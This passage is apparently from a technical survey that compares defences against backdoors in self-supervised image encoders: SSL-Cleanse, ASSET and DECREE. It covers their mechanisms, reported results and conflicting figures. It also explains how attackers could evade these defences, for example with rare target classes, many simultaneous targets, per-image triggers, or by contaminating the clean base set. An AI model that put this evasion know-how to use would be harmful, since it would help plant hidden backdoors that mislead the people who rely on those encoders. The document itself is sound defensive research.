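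Splitting the target class over several clusters should harm detection less than merging it with other classes. If K-means divides the Rottweilers into puppies and adult dogs, a strong trigger may move images close to both groups, and both clusters could have unusually small triggers. Either one is enough to flag the encoder.

The problem is more serious if the defender's images do not show the target at all. If the target is a digit, as in one of Feng and colleagues' attacks, clustering CIFAR-10 images produces no cluster of digits for which SSL-Cleanse could invert the right trigger. It might still find a cluster near the digits in the embedding space, but this is not guaranteed.

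SSL-Cleanse's evaluation largely avoids this problem because SSL-Backdoor and CTRL plant their triggers on training images. The target is therefore a class in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, and a sample of a few thousand images almost certainly includes it. But an attacker who modifies a finished encoder can choose any target. DECREE does not depend on the attacker's choice because it does not specify where the embeddings of stamped images should cluster.

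Triggered images may also lie some distance from every cluster of clean images. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing backdoors during contrastive training, looks for training images whose embeddings are packed unusually closely together. To separate the poisoned images from harmless dense groups, it measures each image's average distance to ten clean images from every class and keeps the smallest average. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images were clearly farther from the nearest class than the harmless ones.

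This could weaken SSL-Cleanse even when it has a good cluster of the target class. Its loss rewards closeness to actual Rottweiler pictures, but an attack on a classifier can succeed without that closeness, so the attacker's own trigger may score poorly in the search. The 150 missed encoders could include such cases, but Zheng and colleagues' detection counts do not distinguish them from weak backdoors.

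### Several targets at once

If an attacker planted several triggers, each with its own target, SSL-Cleanse could in principle find them all, because it runs a separate search for each cluster. The main experiments do not test this, but the anomaly index gives some idea of what would happen.

If six of ten clusters are clean and need triggers of 66 to 80 pixels, while the four target clusters need only 15 to 18, the smallest trigger still has an index of about 3.2, above the cut-off of 2. With five targets at 15 to 19 pixels and five clean clusters at 70 to 80, the median falls between the two groups and the index drops to 0.7. The test then finds no outlier, even though half the clusters have tiny triggers.

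With 100 clusters, an attacker would need about 50 targets to defeat the median in this way, and few attackers are likely to target half the concepts an encoder has learned. A more realistic problem is that several targets may share a cluster. The defender would then recover at most one area-penalised and one magnitude-penalised trigger for that cluster, and a repair based on these could leave the other backdoors in place.

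### Large and unbalanced collections

In both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, the classes have similar numbers of images. The main experiments do not cover data scraped from the web, which contains many pictures of people and cats and very few of most other things.

On imbalanced data, K-means often splits a large, varied group before giving a small one its own centre, because doing so reduces the total distance between images and their centres more. If one image in 10,000 shows the target, a random sample of 10,000 contains one such image on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. A single image can't form a useful cluster, whatever the value of $K$. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder for SSL-Cleanse to detect by choosing a rare target, without making the trigger any harder to see.

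Zheng and colleagues object to Neural Cleanse partly because its computation grows with the square of the number of classes, which would be very large for self-supervised data. But SSL-Cleanse still runs two searches for every cluster, and with 100 clusters on ImageNet-100 it needs no fewer searches than going class by class.

*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) runs Neural Cleanse with 1,000 optimisation steps per class. At the same number of steps, SSL-Cleanse would need 200,000 for 100 clusters and 20 million for 10,000 clusters. The defender also has to run K-means for every candidate $K$ before the search begins. Stopping most searches early, as Neural Cleanse can, could reduce the computation but would not change how it grows with the number of clusters.

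### Removing the backdoor

SSL-Cleanse can also repair the encoder by using the trigger it has recovered. The defender makes a copy $f'$ of the backdoored encoder $f$ and trains the copy to ignore the trigger, while the original stays fixed:

1. Take a clean image $x_i$ from each cluster and make two altered views of it, $x_{i1}$ and $x_{i2}$.
2. Stamp the recovered trigger on the second view in half the cases, which gives $\hat{x}_{i2}$.
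3. Adjust the copy so that $f'(\hat{x}_{i2})$ becomes more similar to $f(x_{i1})$.

A backdoored encoder can serve as the teacher because it handles clean images normally and receives only the view without the trigger. When the copy receives an image of a ship with the trigger, it has to produce the embedding that the original produces for the same image without the trigger. Half of the training pairs have no trigger, which keeps the copy accurate on ordinary images. Zheng and colleagues chose the even split to give equal weight to removing the attack and preserving accuracy.

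In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the repair lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 2%, with an average of 0.3%, and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. It worked on both patch and global triggers.

These results are better than those of most other repairs. Zhu and colleagues argue that removing a backdoor after training usually makes the encoder less useful, because the damage is already part of the model. In *SSLDefender*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse's repair to work without labels. The adapted repair uses a recovered trigger to find suspicious neurons and sets their outputs to zero. On a BYOL encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with BadEncoder, it reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 14.3%, but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 66.4%. The method they proposed, which trains a copy of the encoder with a teacher much as SSL-Cleanse does, reached an ASR of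 1.9% with no loss of accuracy.

This would support retraining over deleting neurons, but the *SSLDefender* figures need checking. In its comparison of repair methods, all twelve standard deviations for the SSL-Backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 reappear in the same order for the CorruptEncoder attack on Tiny-ImageNet. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce this match by chance. The paper also wrongly describes SSL-Cleanse as a method that filters out poisoned data and trains a new encoder on the rest.

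*GhostEncoder* (2023) independently tests SSL-Cleanse's repair step. GhostEncoder is an attack that modifies an already trained encoder and spreads a faint trigger across the whole image, with a different pattern for each image. The test skipped the detection step and supplied the true triggers, which should make the repair easier. The encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, and the table gives results for classifiers on three other datasets.

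| Classifier's task | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | ASR before repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.3% | 24.1% | 96.6% | 7.8% |
| GTSRB | 64.9% | 5.9% | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 56.0% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 24.1% |

On STL-10 and GTSRB, the repair removed the backdoor but left the encoder almost useless. On GTSRB, the ASR of zero means little because the classifier recognised only 5.9% of ordinary traffic signs. On SVHN, there was hardly a backdoor to remove, because a clean encoder already assigned 21.0% of the triggered images to the target class.

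*GhostEncoder* attributes this result to the trigger, which affects every pixel and changes from image to image. Covering every pixel cannot be the whole explanation, since CTRL's trigger does so too and Zheng and colleagues removed it with little loss. The variation between images is a more likely cause. Implementation may also matter, because the test ran only two rounds of optimisation and used the March 2023 version of SSL-Cleanse, whose paper describes it as a defence against two patch attacks.

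The test does not measure whether SSL-Cleanse would have detected GhostEncoder. GhostEncoder puts a different pattern on each picture, so a search for one fixed trigger may find nothing small enough to stand out. The defender would then have no recovered trigger to start the repair from.

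## How does ASSET find poisoned images in an unlabelled training set?

ASSET (Active Separation via Offset) looks for poisoned images in the training set, whereas DECREE and SSL-Cleanse check whether an encoder has a backdoor. Pan and colleagues built it for supervised learning, self-supervised learning, and transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing network to a new task with labelled data. The procedure is nearly the same in all three, but many of their supporting experiments cover only supervised training.

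ASSET requires a small set of clean, unlabelled images, called the base set, which should contain the same kinds of images as the training set. Pan and colleagues normally used 1,000 images. They assume that the attacker has poisoned no more than half of the training data.

Poisoned images often don't stand out in ordinary contrastive training, so ASSET trains another network, the detector, to respond differently to clean and poisoned images.

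### Two opposing pressures

Pan and colleagues train the detector to give flat outputs on the base set and uneven outputs on the suspect set. These two objectives roughly cancel on clean images, which occur in both sets. Poisoned images occur only in the suspect set, so training only pushes their outputs to be uneven.

The detector has $k$ outputs, and the variance loss measures how uneven they are. If $f(x)_i$ is the $i$-th output for image $x$ and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average of all $k$ outputs, the loss is

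$$L_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(f(x)_i - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

Ten equal outputs give a loss of 0. If one output is 10 and the other nine are 0, the average is 1. The squared difference from the average is 81 for the first output and 1 for each of the others, so the loss is 90/10, or 9.

The formula needs no label because it doesn't matter which output is large. When labels are available, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss on the suspect set, which separates the images sooner. They still use the variance loss on the base set because a small batch may lack some classes, which disturbs a label-based loss more.

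With $D_b$ as the base set and $D_s$ as the suspect set, the detector should minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D_b|} \sum_{x \in D_b} L_{\text{var}}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_s|} \sum_{x \in D_s} L_{\text{var}}(x)$$

A short calculation shows why this separates the images. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the suspect set is poisoned, and that the detector's average loss is $L_{\text{clean}}$ on clean images and $L_{\text{poison}}$ on poisoned ones. If the base set is representative of the clean images, the expression becomes

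$$L_{\text{clean}} - \big[(1-\varepsilon) L_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{poison}}\big] = \varepsilon \, (L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{poison}})$$

The detector can lower this value only by giving poisoned images a higher loss than clean ones, even though the defender has not marked which images are poisoned.

Pan and colleagues found that training was unstable when they optimised both parts at once. They therefore alternate, lowering the loss on a batch from the base set in one step and raising it on a batch from the suspect set in the next. This was stable in their experiments, but they have no theory of when it converges.

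### Why one offset is not enough

The factor $\varepsilon$ in the last formula makes the useful part of the signal small when the attacker poisons few images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it is a hundredth of the difference in loss. A batch of 128 images then contains 1.3 poisoned images on average, and about 28% of batches contain none, so most of the upward pressure on the loss falls on clean images.

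Long training causes a different problem, because a large network can memorise individual images. The calculation uses the base set to represent clean images in general, but the network may learn to give a low loss to the 1,000 images in the base set and a high loss to everything in the suspect set, clean or not. Pan and colleagues expect this with attacks that need many rounds of training to work, such as CTRL.

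BadNets is a standard attack on supervised training that stamps a patch on images and gives them false labels. In tests with 5% of the data poisoned this way, the single offset caught 39.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean ones, barely better than flagging images at random. With 20% poisoned, it caught 96.6% and wrongly flagged only 0.83%.

### Concentrating the poison

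ASSET solves both problems by raising the loss only on images that are probably poisoned. If a share $\rho$ of the selected images is poisoned, and the clean images among them are typical, then $\rho$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula. When 80% of the selected images are poisoned, the signal is 80 times as strong as when 1% are.

A second, smaller offset selects these images. Pan and colleagues call it the inner loop, and the detector's own training the outer loop. The full procedure is:

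1. Train an encoder on the suspect set in the usual way. It will contain the backdoor if the attack works, but ASSET uses it only to extract features.
2. Take a batch from the base set and adjust the detector to lower its variance loss.
3. Take a batch from the suspect set and use the inner loop to select the images most likely to be poisoned.
4. Adjust the detector to raise its loss on the selected images.
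5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then compute the loss of every image in the suspect set and flag those with an unusually high loss.

The inner loop trains a small network $M$ that receives an image's features and returns a number between 0 and 1. It learns to return 0 for images from the base set and 1 for images from the suspect set. Clean images come with both answers, so $M$ cannot get them all right. If it learned perfectly from equal numbers of images from each set, it would return

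$$M(x) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon} \;\text{ for clean images, and }\; M(x) = 1 \;\text{ for poisoned images}$$

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the value for clean images is 0.497. The gap between this value and 1 doesn't shrink as poisoned images become rarer, unlike the signal in the single offset. In practice $M$ learns from small batches, so its scores are much noisier.

$M$ has only two layers and 128 hidden neurons, because a larger network could memorise the images as the detector does. Such a small network could not learn to recognise triggers from raw pixels, so it uses the features of an encoder trained on the suspect data. Those features don't completely separate clean and poisoned images, but they only have to be good enough to produce a batch of mostly poisoned images.

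For BadNets at 5%, adding the inner loop raised the true positive rate (TPR) from 39.0% to 99.5%. Pan and colleagues give the full method's false positive rate (FPR) as 5.24% in this comparison but 0.55% in several other places, so 5.24% is probably an error. Their definition of the loss for $M$ also has a sign error. As written, it would push the scores of base-set images towards 1 as well, so anyone implementing ASSET should use the standard binary cross-entropy instead.

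The extra training adds to the computing time. For supervised training on CIFAR-10, ASSET took half an hour on one graphics card, after half an hour spent training the feature extractor. In self-supervised training, the feature extractor is a complete encoder, which Pan and colleagues trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 200. The developer then has to train a second encoder on the filtered images.

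### Two thresholds

Both loops need a cut-off. The inner loop can miss many poisoned images as long as most of the images it selects are poisoned, but the final decision has to catch nearly all the poisoned images, even if it also removes a few clean ones.

The inner loop selects images whose Adjusted Outlyingness is at least 2. This existing statistic measures how far a value is from the batch median relative to the spread of the batch, with an allowance for skewed data. Pan and colleagues use it because selecting a fixed number of images per batch would not work when some batches contain several poisoned images and others none.

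To decide which images are poisoned, ASSET first sets aside the half with the highest losses, which should include all the poisoned images. It fits a normal curve to the losses of the rest, then flags every image whose loss has a probability density below $10^{-6}$ under that curve. If it fitted two normal curves, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, both would tend to fit the clean majority when few images are poisoned.

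For a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, this cut-off is about 5.1 standard deviations from the mean. Pan and colleagues state that it keeps more than 99.99% of the images that follow the fitted curve. But ASSET fits the curve to only the lower half of the losses, which makes it too narrow and centres it too low. If clean losses followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, ASSET would flag about 1% of clean images. This estimate is only a rough guide because the detector squeezes clean losses close to zero, but 1% is closer to the reported false positive rates than 0.01% is.

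With these thresholds, the defender doesn't have to guess how many images the attacker poisoned, unlike with Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE. In supervised tests with two attacks and poisoning rates from 0.05% to 50%, ASSET left at most 17 poisoned images in the training set.

### What the total-variation argument proves

Pan and colleagues support ASSET with a result from statistics known as Le Cam's bound. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. When images from the distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve in telling them apart is

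$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \|P_1 - P_2\|_{\text{TV}}\big)$$

If the distance is 0.6, even the best possible detector misclassifies 20% of images. Pan and colleagues argue that a poisoned image contains something that clean images never contain, so the distance is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

The existence of such a detector is little evidence that ASSET can find it from 1,000 clean images and a mixed training set. A complete list of the poisoned images would also be a perfect detector, but nobody has one. Pan and colleagues describe their method as an effort to find a good detector and leave open how many clean images it needs in theory.

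The premise can also fail. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, triggers are fundamentally indistinguishable from ordinary features. An attacker can use a rare natural feature as the trigger, or one that is already in the data, such as the paper's example of a tennis ball in ImageNet. Clean images then contain the trigger too, so the distance between the two distributions may be well below 1. The patches and frequency patterns in Pan and colleagues' self-supervised tests are artificial, so the premise is reasonable for those attacks.

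### Results on self-supervised training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 with the same three triggers that got past most of the adapted filters: a checkerboard patch, a coloured square and CTRL's global pattern. They used three contrastive methods and masked autoencoding, with a base set of 1,000 images from each dataset's test set. The last two columns give CTRL's attack success rate (ASR) before and after filtering.

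| Dataset | Training method | TPR, checkerboard | TPR, coloured square | TPR, CTRL | Highest FPR | CTRL's ASR before | CTRL's ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 0.69% | 81.4% or 61.4% | 2.47% |
| | MoCo v3 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 0.49% | 56.3% | 3.70% |
| | BYOL | 95.9% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 0.57% | 39.7% | 4.36% |
| | Masked autoencoder | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 0.73% | 15.9% | 3.42% |
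| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 95.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0.34% | 25.0% | 1.36% |
| | MoCo v3 | 92.5% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 0.23% | 23.6% | 2.12% |
| | BYOL | 90.5% | 88.6% | 97.4% | 0.21% | 40.9% | 1.44% |
| | Masked autoencoder | 97.8% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 0.27% | 30.7% | 1.66% |

These detection rates are far above those of the competing filters, the best of which averaged 25.7% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Filtering also did not reduce the encoders' accuracy on clean images. With SimCLR and CTRL, this accuracy was 85.3% before filtering and 85.9% after. Pan and colleagues do not report how much the figures vary between repeated runs, so the small improvement may be due to chance.

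The remaining ASR of 2.47% is close to the 1.78% for an encoder trained on clean data. On ImageNet-100, the rates after filtering are also low, but clean encoders there had rates of only about 0.3%, so the trigger still seems to have a weak effect.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the CTRL attack poisoned 500 images. At a TPR of 97.4%, ASSET left 13 of them in the training set, evidently too few to keep the backdoor working. The backdoor might survive at a higher poisoning rate. At 5%, which Pan and colleagues did not test for CTRL, the same TPR would leave 65 poisoned images, and a few dozen were enough to keep the backdoor working in Li and colleagues' test of a density filter.

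The patch attacks hardly worked. With masked autoencoding on CIFAR-10, the checkerboard trigger sent 83 test images to the target class, compared with 70 for a clean encoder, but ASSET still caught 97.2% of the poisoned images. It seems to detect that an image differs from the base set, whether or not the image helps create a backdoor.

This helps when an attack is too weak for other detectors to find. But ASSET could also flag harmless images of a kind that the base set lacks, because nothing would offset the pressure on those images in the suspect set. This hardly mattered in the tests, because both datasets have balanced classes and the base set came from the same source. In a scraped collection, a kind of image that makes up one in 10,000 would be missing from about 90% of random base sets of 1,000 images.

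### The number of outputs

ASSET uses no labels in self-supervised training, but Pan and colleagues normally gave the detector as many outputs as the dataset has classes, a number that a defender with unlabelled data may not know. They therefore repeated the test with different numbers of outputs, using the CTRL attack and SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

| Detector outputs | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 0.02% |
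| 10 | 97.4% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 0.34% |
| 1,000 | 92.6% | 2.81% |

ASSET's TPR stays above 90% with too many or too few outputs, so the defender doesn't need to know the number of classes. Too many outputs do more harm than too few, because an FPR of 2.81% means losing about 1,400 clean images. SSL-Cleanse depends much more on its number of clusters, which determines what it searches for.

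### Conflicting figures

The false positive rate of 0.07% for ten outputs conflicts with the main results, which give 0.69% for what appears to be the same experiment. Both values are too low to affect the conclusion.

CTRL's undefended ASR with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain, since Pan and colleagues give it as both 81.4% and 61.4%. The higher value is more plausible because the ASR was still 81.3% after Spectral Signatures and 81.4% after SPECTRE, which caught almost none of the poisoned images.

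The two poisoning rates given for the patch attacks, 0.5% and 5%, probably belong to different datasets. According to Pan and colleagues' appendix, the attacker poisons half the images of the target class, which is 5% of CIFAR-10 but 0.5% of ImageNet-100. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* has a similar mismatch. It gives a rate of 0.5% for both datasets, with about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 in CIFAR-10, but 2,500 images is 5% of CIFAR-10. The patch results for CIFAR-10 therefore do not show that ASSET can find patch triggers at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

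### An attacker who knows about ASSET

Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against attackers who adapt their poisoned images to escape detection. All these tests used supervised training and covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

When the attacker knew every detail of the method, including the base set and the design of the networks, the TPR ranged from 36.0% to 98.1%. After filtering, the ASR was 58.3% for BadNets and at most 22.5% for the other attacks. Training the classifier to unlearn the images ASSET had flagged brought the ASR below 4% in every case, but in the worst case it also reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%, because ASSET had flagged many clean images too.

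When the attacker did not know which network designs the defender used, ASSET detected at least 83.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate after filtering was below 9%. Pan and colleagues conclude that defenders should keep their designs secret. Secrecy helps only if the attacker cannot guess the designs, and developers often use the same few standard networks.

These results don't carry over directly to encoders. The unlearning step raises the classification loss on flagged images, which requires labels, so an encoder developer would need a different version of that step. Later work also suggests that attacks on contrastive training can evade ASSET. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports that ASSET detected about 5% of the images poisoned by its attack.

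### Where the clean images come from

ASSET's results depend on a base set that is clean and similar to the training data. Pan and colleagues varied the base set's size, source and purity, again in supervised training on CIFAR-10 with a 5% BadNets poisoning rate.

| Base set | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CIFAR-10 images | 98.2% | 1.04% |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% | 0.55% |
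| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 99.5% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 98.6% | 0.81% |
| STL-10 images | 87.3% | 3.21% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1 of them poisoned | 85.4% | 1.27% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 5 of them poisoned | 78.7% | 0.00% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10 of them poisoned | 9.16% | 3.39% |

The size of the clean base set matters least. Ten images worked nearly as well as 5,000, but those ten included one from each class, and a defender without labels would have to pick them by eye.

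Images from a related dataset also worked, but traffic signs made ASSET useless. This failure is not surprising, because traffic signs have too little in common with clean pictures of ships and frogs to offset the pressure on those pictures. The exact figures for traffic signs are odd, though, because ASSET sets its threshold from the half of the images with the lowest losses and should keep most of that half.

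The most serious problem is contamination of the base set. A poisoned image there trains the detector to give flat outputs for images with the trigger, which offsets the pressure on poisoned images as well as clean ones. With perfect learning, ASSET could tolerate some contamination. If 5% of the suspect set and 1% of the base set are poisoned, an ideal version of $M$ would return 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83, for poisoned images and 0.49 for clean ones. But in the experiment with these shares, ASSET missed more than 90% of the poisoned images. One likely reason is that the base set is 50 times smaller than the training set. If both supply batches of the same size, the detector trains on each base image 50 times as often, so ten poisoned ones can have a large effect.

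A developer therefore cannot draw the base set at random from the suspect data. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 images contains ten poisoned ones on average, as many as in the last row of the table. A random sample of ten images would be clean about 90% of the time, but otherwise at least a tenth of the base set would be poisoned.

Other defences that use clean data are also sensitive to contamination of that data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five of them in *META-SIFT*, a paper partly by the same team as ASSET. One poisoned image among 100 reduced a frequency-based filter's detection rate from 99.95% to 3.11%, and ten among 1,000 lowered MNTD's AUC from 99.92% to 62.78%. They somewhat overstate their results when they describe a dramatic decline with less than 1% contamination, since the share ranged from 0.8% to 20% and was below 1% in only one of the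 five tests.

Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining the base set by manual inspection or automatic screening. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, people were good at spotting images with false labels, but close to chance when the attacker had altered only the image, as in all attacks on unlabelled data. A person might notice a coloured square, but CTRL's pattern is designed to be invisible. Zeng and colleagues' automatic method, META-SIFT, selected completely clean base sets under many attacks. It looks for images that a classifier trained on the rest of the data predicts badly, so it would need a different loss for unlabelled images.

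A safer option is to take new photographs or use images from a trusted archive. But those images may differ from the suspect data, and the STL-10 result shows that even a moderate difference can reduce the TPR by 12 percentage points.

More recent defences try to relax the requirement. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of images that experts have checked, keeping the poisoned ones as examples. It compares each unchecked image with the checked ones and gives the most similar ones the most weight when deciding whether the image is poisoned. In supervised tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks that need no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images. Someone still has to identify the first few poisoned images, which is difficult if the trigger is invisible. Han and colleagues also did not test self-supervised training.

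*DEFUSE* (2026) needs no clean sample of the training data because it checks the images that users submit to a finished encoder. It relies on public image generators, encoders and datasets, so the defender must trust those instead. It also leaves the backdoor in the encoder, whereas a developer who uses ASSET can train a new encoder without most of the poisoned images.

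## Which attacks does each detector catch, and which does it miss?

In published tests, DECREE catches strong backdoors with patch triggers but misses the SSL-Backdoor and CTRL attacks. SSL-Cleanse catches most of the encoders backdoored with those two attacks. ASSET found most of the poisoned images in its original paper's tests, but it raised far more false alarms when another team ran it.

The table covers encoders trained on images alone. DECREE and SSL-Cleanse classify whole encoders, so their columns count encoders. ASSET classifies individual images, so its column gives the share of poisoned or triggered images it found. "Not tested" means there is no reported result in the detector's own paper or in the papers by Tao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues.

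| Attack | DECREE | SSL-Cleanse | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Caught 261 of 261 | Not tested | 84.9% in Hou and colleagues' test |
| CorruptEncoder | Caught, ratio about 0.08 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SSL-Backdoor | Missed, ratio about 0.23 | Caught 207 of 300 | 88.6% to 98.2% |
| CTRL | Missed, ratio about 0.23 | Caught 243 of 300 | 91.4% to 98.8%; 89.6% in Hou and colleagues' test |
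| Checkerboard patch | Not tested | Not tested | 90.5% to 97.8% |
| DRUPE | Missed 10 of 10 in Tao and colleagues' test | Not tested | 94.7% in Hou and colleagues' test |
| WaNet and a sample-specific trigger, tried on encoders | No working backdoor to find | Not tested | Not tested |

False-alarm rates also differ. DECREE wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean encoders, and SSL-Cleanse 12.3%. ASSET, run with its usual settings on unlabelled images, wrongly flagged at most 0.73% of clean images in the ASSET paper's tests, but 4.0% to 30.2% in the tests by Hou and colleagues shown in the table.

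### Why DECREE misses SSL-Backdoor and CTRL

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on three poisoning-only attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder, for which the ratio of trigger size to image size was about 0.08, just under the threshold of 0.1. It missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, for which the ratio was about 0.23. A threshold high enough to catch these two would also have flagged the clean encoders in their other examples, which had ratios between 0.111 and 0.191.

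Feng and colleagues say DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor because they designed it for backdoors with an attack success rate above 99%, and their SSL-Backdoor encoder had a rate below 10%. They say it missed CTRL because they designed it for patch triggers, and CTRL spreads its trigger over the whole image.

The first explanation fits the way DECREE searches. Suppose that a trigger gives a share $p$ of all images the same embedding, while every other pair of images keeps an average similarity of 0.3, about the value on a clean encoder. The average similarity over all pairs is then

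$$S = p^2 + 0.3\,(1 - p^2)$$

DECREE requires $S$ to be above 0.99, so $p$ must be at least 0.993. A trigger that works on 48% of images gives an $S$ of 0.46. The search could still find a more effective pattern than the attacker's, but that pattern would probably have to be larger.

Zheng and colleagues describe the two misses as a failure against attacks that do not alter the training process, and they give DECREE's detection accuracy on these attacks as about 50%. The appendix reports ratios for them, not an accuracy. If half the encoders in a test are clean, a detector that flags nothing is right half the time, so the 50% may be just another way of reporting the two misses.

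The result for CorruptEncoder also contradicts their explanation, because DECREE catches it even though its attacker also only poisons the data. CorruptEncoder uses a patch trigger and had an ASR above 90% in its own paper's tests. The strength of the backdoor and the shape of the trigger therefore seem to affect DECREE's detection more than whether the attacker controlled the training. This inference rests on one approximate ratio per attack, and CorruptEncoder's ratio is close enough to the threshold that DECREE could miss other encoders attacked in the same way.

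WaNet and the sample-specific trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of only about 10% on encoders. Feng and colleagues attribute this to self-supervised training, which has no target label to associate with such a trigger. *GhostEncoder* weakens this explanation, because its trigger also covers the whole image and varies between images, yet its attack reached an ASR of 96.6% on STL-10.

### The same attack at different strengths

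SSL-Backdoor is much stronger in some papers than in others. Pan and colleagues obtained an ASR below 10% on CIFAR-10 with its coloured-square trigger, even after poisoning half the images of the target class. Zheng and colleagues report 38% to 48% on the same dataset. On ImageNet-100, they report 32% to 35%, whereas CorruptEncoder reports 5.5% for SSL-Backdoor on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

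The patch's position could account for part of the gap, since in CTRL's experiments a patch worked much better at random positions than in a fixed corner. The patch's size and the training method also affect the result.

Papers may also count successes differently. For clean encoders on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues report an ASR of 1.8% with SimCLR, while Hou and colleagues report 10.2%, most likely because they include test images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the dataset. If so, an ASR of 10% would mean no backdoor in Hou and colleagues' paper but a small, real effect in Pan and colleagues' paper.

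CTRL's strength varies less. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the CTRL paper reports an ASR of 85.3%, Zheng and colleagues 81.8%, and Pan and colleagues either 81.4% or 61.4%. Hou and colleagues measured 63.8% when they trained the classifier on clean data, and 95.4% when 1% of the classifier's training images also carried the trigger. If the CTRL encoder that Feng and colleagues scanned had a similar ASR, a weak attack cannot explain why DECREE missed it.

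SSL-Cleanse's detection results also seem to depend on attack strength. For each setting, the next table lists the ASR that Zheng and colleagues report and the number of backdoored encoders, out of 50, that SSL-Cleanse caught.

| Dataset | Training method | SSL-Backdoor ASR | Caught | CTRL ASR | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 48.3% | 35 | 60.5% | 36 |
| | SimCLR | 42.2% | 33 | 81.8% | 39 |
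| | MoCo v2 | 38.0% | 31 | 77.5% | 37 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 33.2% | 38 | 45.1% | 43 |
| | SimCLR | 31.9% | 34 | 45.0% | 46 |
| | MoCo v2 | 35.1% | 36 | 35.7% | 42 |

On CIFAR-10, SSL-Cleanse catches more backdoored encoders as the attack success rate (ASR) rises across all six settings. The ASR more than doubles from the weakest setting to the strongest, but SSL-Cleanse catches only eight more encoders. It still misses 11 of 50 when the trigger works on more than 80% of images, so weak attacks do not explain all its misses.

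SSL-Cleanse caught more backdoored encoders on ImageNet-100 (239 of 300) than on CIFAR-10 (211 of 300), even though the attacks had lower success rates on ImageNet-100. Part of the reason may be that a 35% success rate is further above chance with 100 classes than with ten. SSL-Cleanse also wrongly flagged more clean encoders on ImageNet-100 (46 of 300) than on CIFAR-10 (28 of 300). The difference between its true and false positive rates was therefore similar on the two datasets, at 64 percentage points for ImageNet-100 and 61 for CIFAR-10.

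The choice of target class made little difference. Zheng and colleagues planted backdoors targeting each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, and detection accuracy was above 75% for every class.

Their claim of an ASR above 98% for CTRL on ImageNet-100 is also in doubt, because the table shows that their own encoders reached 36% to 45%. This is much closer to the 20% to 39% in the CTRL paper. The ImageNet-100 detection results are therefore for backdoors of moderate strength.

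### Should a backdoor that rarely works count as a miss?

Feng and colleagues have a reasonable case for leaving out weak backdoors. If triggered images reach the target class no more often than they would with a clean encoder, the attack has failed. Flagging that encoder would lead the defender to reject a usable model without preventing any harm.

But an ASR of 10% is harmless only if clean encoders have about the same rate. Suppose the clean rate is 1.8% and an attacker submits 20 different triggered photographs, each with an independent chance of success. At an ASR of 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, compared with 30% on a clean encoder. That might be enough for an attacker who needs to get past a content filter only once.

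The ASR also describes only one classifier, while other developers may build many different ones on the same encoder. A trigger that seldom or never produces the target class can still cause other errors, as in the CTRL paper's transfer experiment from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

It seems fairest to count a miss by an encoder scanner only when the trigger clearly has more effect on the scanned encoder than on a clean one. DECREE's result for SSL-Backdoor is therefore weak evidence either way, because the encoder may hardly have had a backdoor. Its result for CTRL is probably a real miss. It would be more useful to test DECREE on SSL-Backdoor encoders with backdoors as strong as those of Zheng and colleagues, and the calculation above suggests that DECREE would have trouble with them too.

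ASSET needs a different rule because it detects poisoned images, and an image is poisoned whether or not the attack succeeds. It found more than 88% of the poisoned images even in the patch attacks that barely worked. This helps a developer who plans to retrain on the same data with another method, because the same images could then produce a stronger backdoor.

### DeDe: rebuilding the image from its embedding

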